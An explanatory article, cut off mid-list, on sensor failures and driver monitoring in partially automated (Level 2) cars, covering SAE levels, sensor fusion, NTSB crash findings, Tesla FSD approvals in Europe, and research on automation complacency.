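# Sensor failures and driver monitoring in partially automated cars

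## What partial automation does and what it leaves to the driver

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a person in the driver's seat keeps watching the road. Carmakers sell it under brand names such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. None of these systems makes the car self-driving. The person is a supervising driver, who has to notice the automation's mistakes, correct them in time, and is responsible for the result. These cars also have a driver monitoring system, typically a small camera facing the driver and software that issues alerts when it judges that the driver is not paying attention.

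Suppose such a car is steering itself down a city street at 50 km/h (31 mph) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. If the car does not slow, it will reach her in a little under three seconds. Hard braking on dry asphalt, at about 8 metres per second squared, takes roughly 12 metres to stop it. That leaves the driver about two seconds to see her, realise that the car is not going to brake, and get a foot on the pedal. If the software has not detected her, it gives no warning. An automation error that comes without a warning is called a silent failure. The driver may also lose some of the two seconds waiting for the car to brake, because until braking starts, a car that has detected her feels the same from the driver's seat as one that has not.

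Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of its owner's manual, that the system may not always detect pedestrians and cyclists or react properly to them. It also warns that the driver monitoring system may fail to alert a driver who is not paying attention.

### The SAE levels

The standard vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021 edition), sorts automation into six levels according to who does which part of the "dynamic driving task", which is the continuous work of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events.

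| Level | What the system does | Who must detect hazards | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Driver | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Supervise constantly and step in as needed |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives, in limited conditions | System | Take over when the system asks |
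| 4, high automation | Drives, in limited conditions | System | Nothing while it is engaged |
| 5, full automation | Drives, in all conditions | System | Nothing while it is engaged |

The most important division is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 car usually detects a pedestrian and brakes, but the driver is still responsible for detecting her. The blog Safe Autonomy (2021) points out that a system can therefore miss a given object and still meet the definition of Level 2. J3016 defines the levels and is not presented as a safety standard, and the blog argues that a car that did only the minimum for Level 2 would be unlikely to be safe.

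At Level 3 the system has to detect the pedestrian, and the driver may look away but must stay able to resume driving. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry based on J3016, requires the driver to respond to a takeover request, which is the car's signal to resume control, and to an obvious vehicle failure that makes manual driving necessary, such as a burst tyre. So a Level 3 driver waits for a signal that a Level 2 driver cannot count on getting.

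Legal responsibility also shifts with the level of automation, though sources differ on how far. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) places liability on the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards. In China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), Liu Fawang, an official at a centre under China's industry ministry, said that the driver is responsible at Levels 1 and 2, but that the driver, the carmaker and the system's supplier can share responsibility at Level 3.

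SAE assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, not how the driver behaves. In its own example, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control engaged still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Neither watching a film in a Level 2 car nor improving its software makes it a Level 3 car. Carmakers advertise "Level 2+" and even "Level 2++", but someone who worked on the 2021 revision told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that no such levels exist.

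### From the sensors to the brakes

Partially automated cars detect their surroundings mainly with four kinds of sensor. Cameras capture colour, shape, lane markings and brake lights, but distance has to be inferred from their images. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure distance, and the change in the echo's frequency shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. Lidar times pulses of laser light to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Ultrasonic sensors time pulses of sound over a few metres, so they are mainly useful for parking.

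Carmakers combine these sensors differently. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E had one forward camera and five radars, while Tesla relies on cameras. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Mercedes-Benz's newest Level 2 system uses 10 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors.

Software must process raw sensor signals in several steps before the car can brake for a pedestrian. It first identifies a patch of pixels or a cluster of echoes as a pedestrian (detection). It then links these detections from one moment to the next to determine which way the pedestrian is moving (tracking), and estimates where the pedestrian will be in a second or two (prediction). Finally, it chooses a path and a speed (planning) and sends commands to the steering and brakes. In a car with several kinds of sensor, sensor fusion combines their data into one estimate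 of the car's surroundings, and can introduce errors of its own.

The system can fail to respond to the pedestrian at any of these stages. Sun glare may hide her from the camera. The detector may mistake her for part of a parked van, or the tracker may lose her behind one. The software may predict that she will stay on the kerb. Even if all of these steps work, the planner may hold the car's speed because the estimate is not certain enough to trigger braking. The driver cannot tell these cases apart, since the car keeps going in each of them.

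Not every car uses separate software for these steps. In *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*, Levin reports that Ford's head of driver assistance, Sammy Omari, described today's BlueCruise as a combination of modules from several suppliers. Tesla instead trains a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera images into driving. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), the same network also generates the picture of the surroundings on the car's centre screen. A driver who checks that screen to see whether the car has noticed a pedestrian is therefore relying on the same network that may have missed the pedestrian.

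The driver's eyes, judgement and braking foot form a second chain alongside the first. The driver monitoring system monitors only this second chain. On the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, and software starts a timer when they turn away from the road ahead. The system can prompt the driver to look at the road, but it cannot warn that a pedestrian has stepped out. Its first alert comes after the driver has looked away for five seconds, by which time the episode on the city street is over.

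Tesla Mag's *« Pas suffisamment attentif »* describes a function in Tesla's November 2026 update that can switch on Full Self-Driving when a person driving by hand seems inattentive, for instance while reaching for something on the back seat. The automation then covers for the driver, who is still supposed to supervise it.

### Cruise control, lane centring and emergency braking

Most Level 2 systems combine two older functions. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Either function alone is Level 1.

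Automatic emergency braking is separate from partial automation, although it often uses the same camera and radar. It brakes only when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. SAE leaves it out of its levels of driving automation because it does not take over any part of the driving on a sustained basis.

A partially automated car can steer itself with its emergency braking switched off. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, describes this in the Ford Mach-E. A driver could switch off emergency braking after starting the car and still use BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. The setting returned to "on" at the next start. The forward collision warning, a chime and a visual alert, always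 stayed on. The version of cruise control that follows posted speed limits was also optional, and even when engaged it let the driver set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB has asked Ford to make BlueCruise on new vehicles run only with emergency braking engaged.

The functions also respond to different things. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control by design does not slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the system could mistake a sign or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and that unnecessary hard braking endangers the traffic behind. Emergency braking on the same car has no such cut-off for vehicles, but it requires high confidence from the camera and radar together before it activates, and its pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph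 rule, so drivers had no obvious way to learn of it before they approached a stopped car above that speed.

### What is on sale

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has the widest scope of the systems here because it is meant to drive all the way from a driveway to a destination, including on city streets. Version 15 began reaching US cars on 21 November 2026, and a wide release is promised for December. Older cars with Tesla's previous computer run a reduced "v14.3 Lite", so the feature may behave quite differently in two Teslas even though it has the same name. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that at least twelve EU countries allow the system, under the name Tesla Assisted Driving, and that Musk claims 1.7 million paying customers worldwide.

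BlueCruise and Super Cruise do less and work on fewer roads. Both let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, where they follow the lane and keep pace with traffic, but Levin notes that they don't handle interchanges and merges along a route. Ford plans a second-generation system that will, on a pickup due in autumn 2027. Super Cruise works on more than 20 GM models in the US and was due in Europe in mid-December 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Cadillac Is Bringing GM’s Super Cruise Hands-Free Driving System To Europe*. Mercedes-Benz is preparing MB.Drive Assist Pro, the 27-sensor system, for Germany in the first half of 2027. It covers city driving as well as motorways.

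Allowing hands-free driving does not by itself raise a system's level of automation. The Mach-E has a hands-free BlueCruise mode for mapped highways and a hands-required mode for any type of road, which also checks for a light turning force on the steering wheel. Both are Level 2, and the driver has the same duty to watch the road in each. S&P Global reports that the UN regulation for driver assistance permits hands-free highway driving with constant driver monitoring, that the US never formally banned it, and that mainland China prohibits it.

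Level 3 has become less available in Europe. Mercedes-Benz sold its Drive Pilot in Germany from 2022, at first for traffic jams up to 60 km/h, but has left it out of the updated S-Class and EQS. BMW sold a similar system from 2024 until mid-2026. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* attributes much of the cost to duplicated hardware. A Level 3 car has to cope with a technical fault and stop safely if the driver ignores a takeover request, so Mercedes-Benz duplicated the steering, brakes, power supply and some sensors. A Level 2 car can do without much of that duplication because the driver is there to take over. In China, two Level 3 models won approval in December 2025 for limited use in Beijing and Chongqing, and GM is aiming for an "eyes-off" Super Cruise in 2028, according to Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026). For now, most of the automation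 available to private buyers needs a driver to supervise it.

### How a missed hazard becomes a crash

A partially automated car hits a pedestrian only if the car and the driver both fail within the same few seconds. If the car doesn't detect her but the driver brakes, nobody is hurt, and the only record may be a disengagement in the car's log. Nobody is hurt either if the driver is looking at a phone but the car brakes.

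The NTSB report describes two crashes of this kind, about a week apart in early 2024. Both happened at night and involved a Ford Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise. In San Antonio, Texas, the Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, the Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through a 45 mph work zone when it hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. Investigators found that neither the car nor the driver braked or steered before impact in either crash.

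Both Fords were traveling above 65 mph, so their adaptive cruise control would not have slowed for a vehicle it had detected only as stationary. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking of that generation to reach the confidence needed to activate in such conditions. The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone.

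In San Antonio, the car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes quickly and got past the obstacle moments earlier. In Philadelphia, the car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles, then lost control and struck the barriers. An attentive driver therefore had some chance of avoiding the obstacle, though perhaps not a good one, because when the car ahead swerves late, the driver behind also sees the obstacle late.

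The arithmetic of two layers looks reassuring at first. The chance that a hazard gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(car misses) × P(driver misses, given that the car has missed).

If the car missed one hazard in 10,000 and the driver one in 100, one hazard in a million would get through, provided the driver's rate stayed the same when the car had failed. That rate can't be reliably inferred from ordinary driving. Darkness and glare can keep both the camera and the driver from seeing a hazard. Drivers may also look away more because the car so rarely misses anything, in which case they would miss more hazards as the car improved. In both crashes, the NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation.

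## Three views on relying on a supervising driver

Carmakers, regulators and researchers disagree about how well a driver can make up for the car's mistakes. Tesla and the Dutch and Flemish authorities that approved its system hold that a capable car with a responsible driver is safer than a driver alone. The NTSB and the organisations that rate cars for safety think supervision can work, but only if the car makes the driver pay attention and the system runs only in conditions it can handle. Others, including Waymo, doubt that people can reliably supervise a machine that almost always works. They think the driver should either keep driving or not have to supervise.

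### A capable car and a responsible driver

The case for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is that the driver and the car can each catch what the other misses. Drivers get tired, check their phones, and can look in only one direction at a time. Tesla's eight cameras cover every direction at once for as long as the car is moving.

*Article 39* is Tesla's safety dossier for European regulators, named after the EU provision under which the company asked for exemptions from the usual driver-assistance rules. In it, Tesla says driving with the system is "demonstrably safer than manual driving", even if the software does not perform perfectly. Tesla attributes this to the whole arrangement, including driver monitoring, limits on the system, driver education and the driver's ability to take over. It objects to judging the software by its manoeuvres alone, because the technology is meant "to augment,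 rather than replace, human oversight".

This argument can be strong when the software misses far fewer hazards than a person does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person driving by hand misses one hazard in 100 and the software misses one in 10,000. The car would then miss one-hundredth as many hazards as the person would alone, even if the driver caught none of the software's misses, so the driver wouldn't have to be a good supervisor.

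Real software might miss far more than that, and it is hard to tell from crash records how much more, because they come from cars whose drivers step in. The calculation also leaves out dangers that the automation creates, such as swerving suddenly or braking hard for no reason on a motorway, which a person driving by hand would never have had to correct. Tesla reports rates of major collisions 40 to 69% lower with the system on than in its cars driven by hand with active safety features, but concedes it could not adjust for weather, traffic density or time of day.

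The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 after testing it for more than a year and a half. "Using this driver assistance system correctly makes a positive contribution to road safety," it said. Flanders later approved the system too. Its mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, says in The Brussels Times' *Flanders approves use of self-driving Teslas on public roads* (2026) that the system drives defensively and "can react more quickly and consistently than human drivers in certain situations".

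RDW's word "correctly" matters because a driver who uses the system correctly keeps watching the road, and the main dispute is whether ordinary owners will do that month after month. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected to RDW's sentence in a letter six days after the approval, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW also said at first that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary discussion in June, RDW claimed only that the system was "at least as safe as" those systems.

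Tesla also argues that wide use improves the system. Its network learns from recorded driving, and the most dangerous situations are rare. Owners had driven more than 6.5 billion miles with the system on when Tesla compiled its dossier. Something that happens once in ten million miles would occur about 650 times over that distance, far more often than in a small test fleet. GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time* reports Tesla's claim that its fleet is exposed to more than 500 years of driving every day. But that figure covers the whole fleet and would include driving by hand, so part of the benefit comes from having cameras on the road, whether or not the system is on. Supervised use adds a record of the moments when drivers felt the need to step in.

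For some owners the system is more than a convenience. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night, says her car kept her from hitting a pedestrian. Tesla reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy and described the system as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road". McBride's story is good evidence of what the software can do for a driver with poor sight. It is also worrying, because she might not have seen the pedestrian in time if the car had failed to detect them.

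Elon Musk has sometimes described the driver's role differently from Tesla's dossier. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, he told a shareholder meeting that Tesla would effectively allow texting at the wheel within a month or two, and later said that this depended on the road situation. A driver who is texting is not supervising, so an argument for allowing texting has to be based on the software alone.

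### Supervision that the car enforces

The NTSB met in March 2026 to consider the two fatal Ford crashes. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said she often uses adaptive cruise control in her own partially automated Subaru but avoids lane centring "because I know my own limitations: I will get distracted".

Homendy does not object to the technology in general. She cited the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, which found that rear-end crashes fell by half in cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Unlike those two functions, which back up a person who is driving, partial automation relies on the person as the backup. Homendy said that decades of research across several industries had found people "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks". She listed four earlier crashes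 in which overreliance on automation was a factor, beginning with a fatal one in Williston, Florida, in May 2016.

If distraction is this predictable, a warning in the owner's manual is unlikely to prevent it. The NTSB therefore focuses on the design of the car. After the Williston crash, it asked carmakers to restrict automation to the conditions they had designed it for and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver is engaged. For the same reason, it asked Ford to tie BlueCruise to emergency braking. Homendy also wants the US government to set minimum performance standards, because at present "Automakers are left to create and test to their own standards".

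Rating organisations fill some of the gap. IIHS rates partial automation on its safeguards. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, weighs how much help a system gives against how well it keeps the driver engaged. Both would mark down a car that steers well but doesn't keep its driver attentive.

Restricting where the automation runs should help because it leaves the software fewer ways to go wrong. A motorway has no oncoming traffic on the same carriageway and very few pedestrians. But both Fords crashed in a mode that Ford had already limited to mapped highways, and that mode was still available at night and through roadworks. A useful restriction would probably need to account for speed, darkness and roadworks as well as the type of road.

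RDW and the NTSB agree more than they appear to, since both put a lot of weight on driver monitoring. One difference is how much the car may do when the driver might not be paying attention. One of the exemptions Tesla requested in Europe lets the system begin a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, even if it has just warned the driver for not paying attention. ETSC is concerned about any assisted car that starts manoeuvres by itself or allows hands-off driving.

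Homendy herself raised a problem with enforcement. In 2024, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers adapt to a car's safeguards over time. In her summary, the drivers learned the sequence of alerts and found times within it to do other things. Drivers can evidently learn to meet the monitor's requirements without watching the road much more than before. The NTSB's position only works if people who supervise badly on their own do it adequately when the car prompts them. Homendy offered much more evidence that people supervise badly than that prompting them helps enough.

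### Bainbridge and Endsley on watching automation

Psychologists had doubts about human supervisors long before cars could steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She thought the designers of such plants might see the human operator as unreliable and try to automate the job. The operator would then have to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, and check that the rest was working.

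She thought people were poorly suited to that checking. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An operator will also stop monitoring properly if the machine has worked acceptably for a long time, which researchers now call automation complacency. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

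Bainbridge's deeper objection was that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," even if the operator never tires. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person can. The person therefore can't check those decisions as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how reliably it can assess the results.

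Taking over is hard partly because manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced at manual control. Operators also need a feel for what the plant is doing, and some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. When an operator does have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and handling it takes more skill than normal running.

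Not all of this applies to driving. A driver sees the same road as the cameras, and can tell that the car isn't slowing for a pedestrian without knowing how the software works. Traffic also changes far more than a steady gauge does, so the half-hour limit doesn't necessarily apply to driving. But a driver may have much less time to act than a plant operator. Bainbridge thought a person could shut down a plant by hand if the process could safely wait several minutes. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said, they should not build the process. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb two seconds before the driver must brake and the car doesn't respond, the failure is one of those that develop within seconds.

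Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, turned the worry into a general rule in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). She writes about situation awareness, which is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. She argues that as engineers add automation to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. Slides by Endsley list several causes: operators who trust the machine check it less, the automation may change or remove the feedback they used to get, and people take in less when they watch a task than when they do it.

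Carscoops reports a blunter version of the claim, that driving systems can become more dangerous as they get better. Whether that follows depends on how much the driver's lapses grow. In the earlier example the car missed one hazard in 10,000, and one in a million got past both car and driver. Now improve the car until it misses one in 100,000:

| Driver misses, once the car has improved | Hazards that get past both |
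|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (no change) | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 500,000 |

The improvement makes the car more dangerous only if the driver's lapses increase more than tenfold, because the software now misses a tenth as many hazards. Once the software alone misses fewer than one hazard in a million, even a completely inattentive driver cannot bring the total back up to its original level. Endsley's conundrum is therefore most worrying when automation is reliable enough to make drivers less attentive but still needs their supervision.

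Neither author concluded that engineers should simply remove the person. Endsley offers guidelines for interfaces that keep people involved, but expects the conundrum to "undermine performance and safety in many applications" as long as automation needs human oversight. Bainbridge expected people to remain part of automated systems and wanted computers to support an operator who was still doing the work.

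### Google's commuters and Krikorian's crash

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, tried driver-supervised automation and gave it up. Fortune (2015) reports that in 2012 employees volunteered to use the company's automated Lexus cars on the motorway part of their commute. They had to be ready to take control at any moment. According to Waymo (2016), they signed forms promising to follow its instructions and knew they would be on camera.

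Volunteers who tested Google's cars liked them. One woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But another volunteer turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that test users also napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones at up to 56 mph. Arab News, which ran the same Reuters story, dates the filmed tests to 2013 and says that a couple of days after the napping incident, Google decided to work only on cars that need no human intervention.

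Waymo gave two reasons, that "people trust technology very quickly once they see it works" and that people who have relaxed find it hard to return to driving. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, told reporters that drivers had "lost contextual awareness", which is close to what Endsley means by losing situation awareness. In a later speech quoted in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, he said that better driver assistance makes people more likely to trust it too much.

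This is vivid but limited evidence. The trial lasted only a few weeks, and the volunteers worked for the company that made the car. It shows that a signed promise and a camera did not keep them attentive, but it does not show that prompt alerts and lockouts would also fail. Krafcik was also rejecting a system that alerted drivers when they needed to step in, which resembles the takeover request of a Level 3 car. A silent failure gives the driver even less help because there is no alert. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the story, since it now builds cars with no supervising driver.

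In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Raffi Krikorian (2026) describes a crash he had while supervising his Tesla. Krikorian, now chief technology officer of Mozilla, once ran Uber's self-driving car division, where his team trained safety operators to intervene. He began using Full Self-Driving on highways, then tried it on a local road, where it worked well enough to become a habit. In autumn 2025, he was taking his son to a Boy Scouts meeting through residential streets near San Francisco when the steering wheel of his Model X jerked one way and then the other during a turn, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. He had a concussion, and his children were unhurt.

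Krikorian had his hands on the wheel and did react. He blames the role he had slipped into over three years of flawless driving, monitoring the car and no longer really driving it. "We are asking humans to supervise systems designed to make supervision feel pointless," he writes. The danger lies with a machine that is almost perfect, because it fails too rarely to keep its user alert but still needs a supervisor. Tech Times calls this the "supervision trap."

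Krikorian's argument is stronger than the evidence his crash provides for it. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* treats the accident as the system's failure, but Krikorian says that his memory is hazy and that he doesn't know enough to blame Tesla's technology. It isn't clear that a driver who had been steering by hand until then could have corrected the turn, or would have needed to. The crash does illustrate that a person can face the road with both hands on the wheel and still be slow to understand what the car is doing, a problem that a camera watching the driver's eyes may not solve.

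Habits from automated driving can also cause trouble when the automation is off. Carscoops describes the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years. He wrongly assumed it was engaged, bent down to pick up his phone, and veered into oncoming traffic. Tesla's November 2026 function, which can switch the automation on for an inattentive driver, might help in such a case, but it also gives drivers another reason to expect the car to compensate for their inattention.

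Krikorian wants carmakers to share liability for crashes. He borrows the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for how people absorb the blame when a complex automated system fails. He points to the Chinese carmaker BYD, which announced in July 2025 that it would pay for damage from crashes involving its self-parking feature. Shared liability would give carmakers more reason to prevent inattention, but it would not make drivers react any faster.

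Those who reject supervision altogether can instead keep the driver in physical control, as Homendy does when she leaves lane centring off. This keeps the driver's skills in use, with emergency braking as the backup, but gives up much of what Tesla's customers pay for, including any help the system gives people who drive poorly. The other option is to relieve the driver of the duty to supervise, as Waymo does, which requires a car that can handle its own failures. Level 3 relieves the driver only partly, because the driver must still answer a takeover request, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW have already found even that expensive to sell.

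### The facts in dispute

How much a supervising driver helps depends largely on what the sensors miss. If the software mostly misses hazards that a person would easily see, an attentive driver can compensate, and Tesla's argument about two sets of eyes is a good one. But the driver may also miss hazards that the software misses in darkness or glare. Carmakers also disagree about whether cameras are enough without radar or lidar.

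It is also unclear whether drivers stay attentive over time. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention comes from laboratory tasks, Google's volunteers lost interest within weeks, and Krikorian drove for three years before his crash. None of this shows how often an ordinary owner is looking away or thinking of something else when the car makes a mistake, which is the figure that matters most.

Even an attentive driver may be too slow. Krikorian writes that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after automation hands back control, and the driver approaching the pedestrian has about two seconds. If his figure applied to every supervising driver, watching the road would help little in a sudden emergency. But the figure may not apply to a driver who has already seen the pedestrian and is waiting to see if the car brakes.

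The NTSB's position depends mainly on whether monitoring can restore a driver's attention. Alerts might make drivers look at the road without making them think about it. They might also work less well in the sixth month than in the first, once drivers have learned their timing.

Crash records could in principle settle whether supervised automation is safer overall, even if nobody knew exactly why, but the two sides currently cite different records. Tesla points to its lower collision rates, while Homendy cites a 2024 IIHS finding that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. According to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026), a Reuters investigation found the evidence behind Tesla's European application thinner than the company claims. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) notes that EU countries may vote on that application on 15 December 2026.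 A fair comparison would have to match roads, weather, cars and drivers, and Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not let it match all of these.

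## How sensors and sensor fusion miss pedestrians and stopped vehicles

A partially automated car can miss a pedestrian because none of its sensors detected her, or because one did but the software's confidence was too low to trigger braking. In the second case, the driver may have a clear view of the pedestrian and can then correct the error more easily than one caused by darkness.

### From separate detections to one object

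In the earlier example of a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, suppose the car has one forward camera and one radar. (The figures are illustrative and don't describe any carmaker's system.) The camera's software draws a box around part of the image and gives it a score, perhaps 0.8 for "pedestrian". The radar produces a point with a distance, a direction and a closing speed. Software usually discards detections with very low scores, because otherwise shadows and drain covers would be passed on too. A faintly detected pedestrian can therefore be discarded before the data from the two sensors are combined.

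The software then has to place the camera and radar detections on the same map. The two sensors measure at slightly different moments, and at 50 km/h the car moves 0.7 metres in a twentieth of a second, but the software can easily correct for this. Correcting for a radar that has been knocked out of alignment is harder, because the software first has to detect that the radar has moved. If a parking bump turns the radar by one degree, a pedestrian about 40 metres away appears 0.7 metres to the side of their true position.

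The software then matches new detections to the objects it already tracks, a step called "data association". It predicts where each object should be now and allows a margin of error, called a gate, around that position. A detection inside the gate counts as the same object, and a detection that fits no gate starts a new object. If the gates are too narrow, the software can split one pedestrian into two weakly supported objects, one with only camera evidence and one with only radar evidence. If they are too wide, it can assign her detection to the parked van beside her.

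Once it has matched two detections, the software combines them. Say the camera puts the pedestrian at 44 metres, give or take 4, because distance is hard to judge from a single image, and the radar puts her at 40 metres, give or take 0.2. A standard method weights each measurement by the inverse of its squared error:

distance = (44/4² + 40/0.2²) ÷ (1/4² + 1/0.2²) ≈ 40.01 metres

The radar provides almost all the information about distance, while the camera provides most of the information about direction and what the object is. Fusion is attractive because it combines these strengths, but it depends on both sensors having measured the same object. A van parked at 48 metres, close to the same line of sight, would be as far from the camera's estimate of 44 metres as the pedestrian at 40 metres is, and its radar echo would be much stronger. If the software matches the van's echo to the camera's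 detection of the pedestrian, it places a stationary pedestrian at 47.99 metres. This fused estimate is 8 metres out, compared with 4 metres for the camera alone, but the software treats it as accurate to within 20 centimetres.

The software repeats this process many times a second, and the resulting chain of matches is called a track. It usually treats a new track as tentative until several detections have supported it, and keeps an established track through a few missed detections before dropping it. This filters out many false detections but delays the confirmation of real objects. A car travelling at 72 mph covers 3.2 metres in each tenth of a second of delay.

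Finally, the software compares its confidence in the track with a threshold, which can vary by action. NTSB investigators found that in the 2022 Mach-E, the forward collision warning could respond to a moving object based on radar alone, while automatic emergency braking used the fused camera and radar data. This seems sensible, since needless hard braking can cause a crash, while a needless chime is only annoying.

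A single network such as Tesla's learns much of this from recorded driving, so engineers don't have to write the gates and weights by hand. Its braking still depends on uncertain images, so it can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should.

### Darkness, glare and hidden objects

Darkness mainly affects the camera, because a person in dark clothes reflects little light and dipped headlights illuminate only a limited distance. Radar works equally well at night, though a pedestrian returns a much weaker echo than a car. Low sun can saturate part of an image, leaving a white area where the software can't detect anything. Fog and dust reduce contrast more the farther away an object is, so the road just in front of the car may still look clear when a vehicle 100 metres ahead is no longer visible.

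Some objects are hidden from every sensor until late because something blocks the view. A pedestrian walks out from behind a van, or the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle, a situation testers call a "cut-out". The software then has to start a new track with no earlier detections to draw on and little time to gather more.

Classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar shapes. A network learns what pedestrians and vehicles look like from examples, and an overturned lorry or a person carrying a mattress may not closely resemble any of them. The label may also change from moment to moment, as it did for the woman pushing a bicycle whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Software predicts a cyclist's path differently from that of a stationary object, so each change of label can change her predicted path. Motorcycles can also cause problems because they are narrow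 and often travel to one side of a lane.

### Braking on one sensor or on both

When a car has two sensors, its designers must decide what it should do if only one reports a hazard. Suppose the camera misses 5% of hazards and the radar misses 10%, and that their misses are independent, so a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a hazard, it misses only the 0.5% that both sensors miss (0.05 × 0.10). If it brakes only when both report one, it catches 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90) and misses 14.5%.

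False alarms go the other way. Say the camera wrongly reports 2% of harmless objects as hazards and the radar 5%, again independently.

| The car brakes on a report from | Hazards missed | Harmless objects braked for |
|---|---|---|
| The camera alone | 5% | 2% |
| The radar alone | 10% | 5% |
| Either sensor | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Both sensors together | 14.5% | 0.1% |

Adding a radar to a car's camera, and braking only when both detect a hazard, makes the car miss nearly three times as many hazards as it did with the camera alone. But requiring both sensors to agree also prevents most false alarms. If a car passes 1,000 signs, bridges and parked vehicles for every real hazard, braking on either sensor gives 69 false alarms per hazard, while requiring both gives one. Drivers would not tolerate a car that braked needlessly that often, and some of the cars behind would hit it.

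A car that stops in traffic for no good reason can cause a fatal crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether false alarms caused them.

Real systems usually work with degrees of confidence instead of a yes or no from each sensor. One way to do this is to start with the odds that an object is a hazard and multiply them for each piece of evidence. The multiplier is the chance of that evidence if the hazard is real, divided by the chance of it if there is no hazard. With the rates above:

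- a radar detection multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18
- a camera detection multiplies them by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5
- no detection by the camera multiplies them by 0.05/0.98 ≈ 0.051

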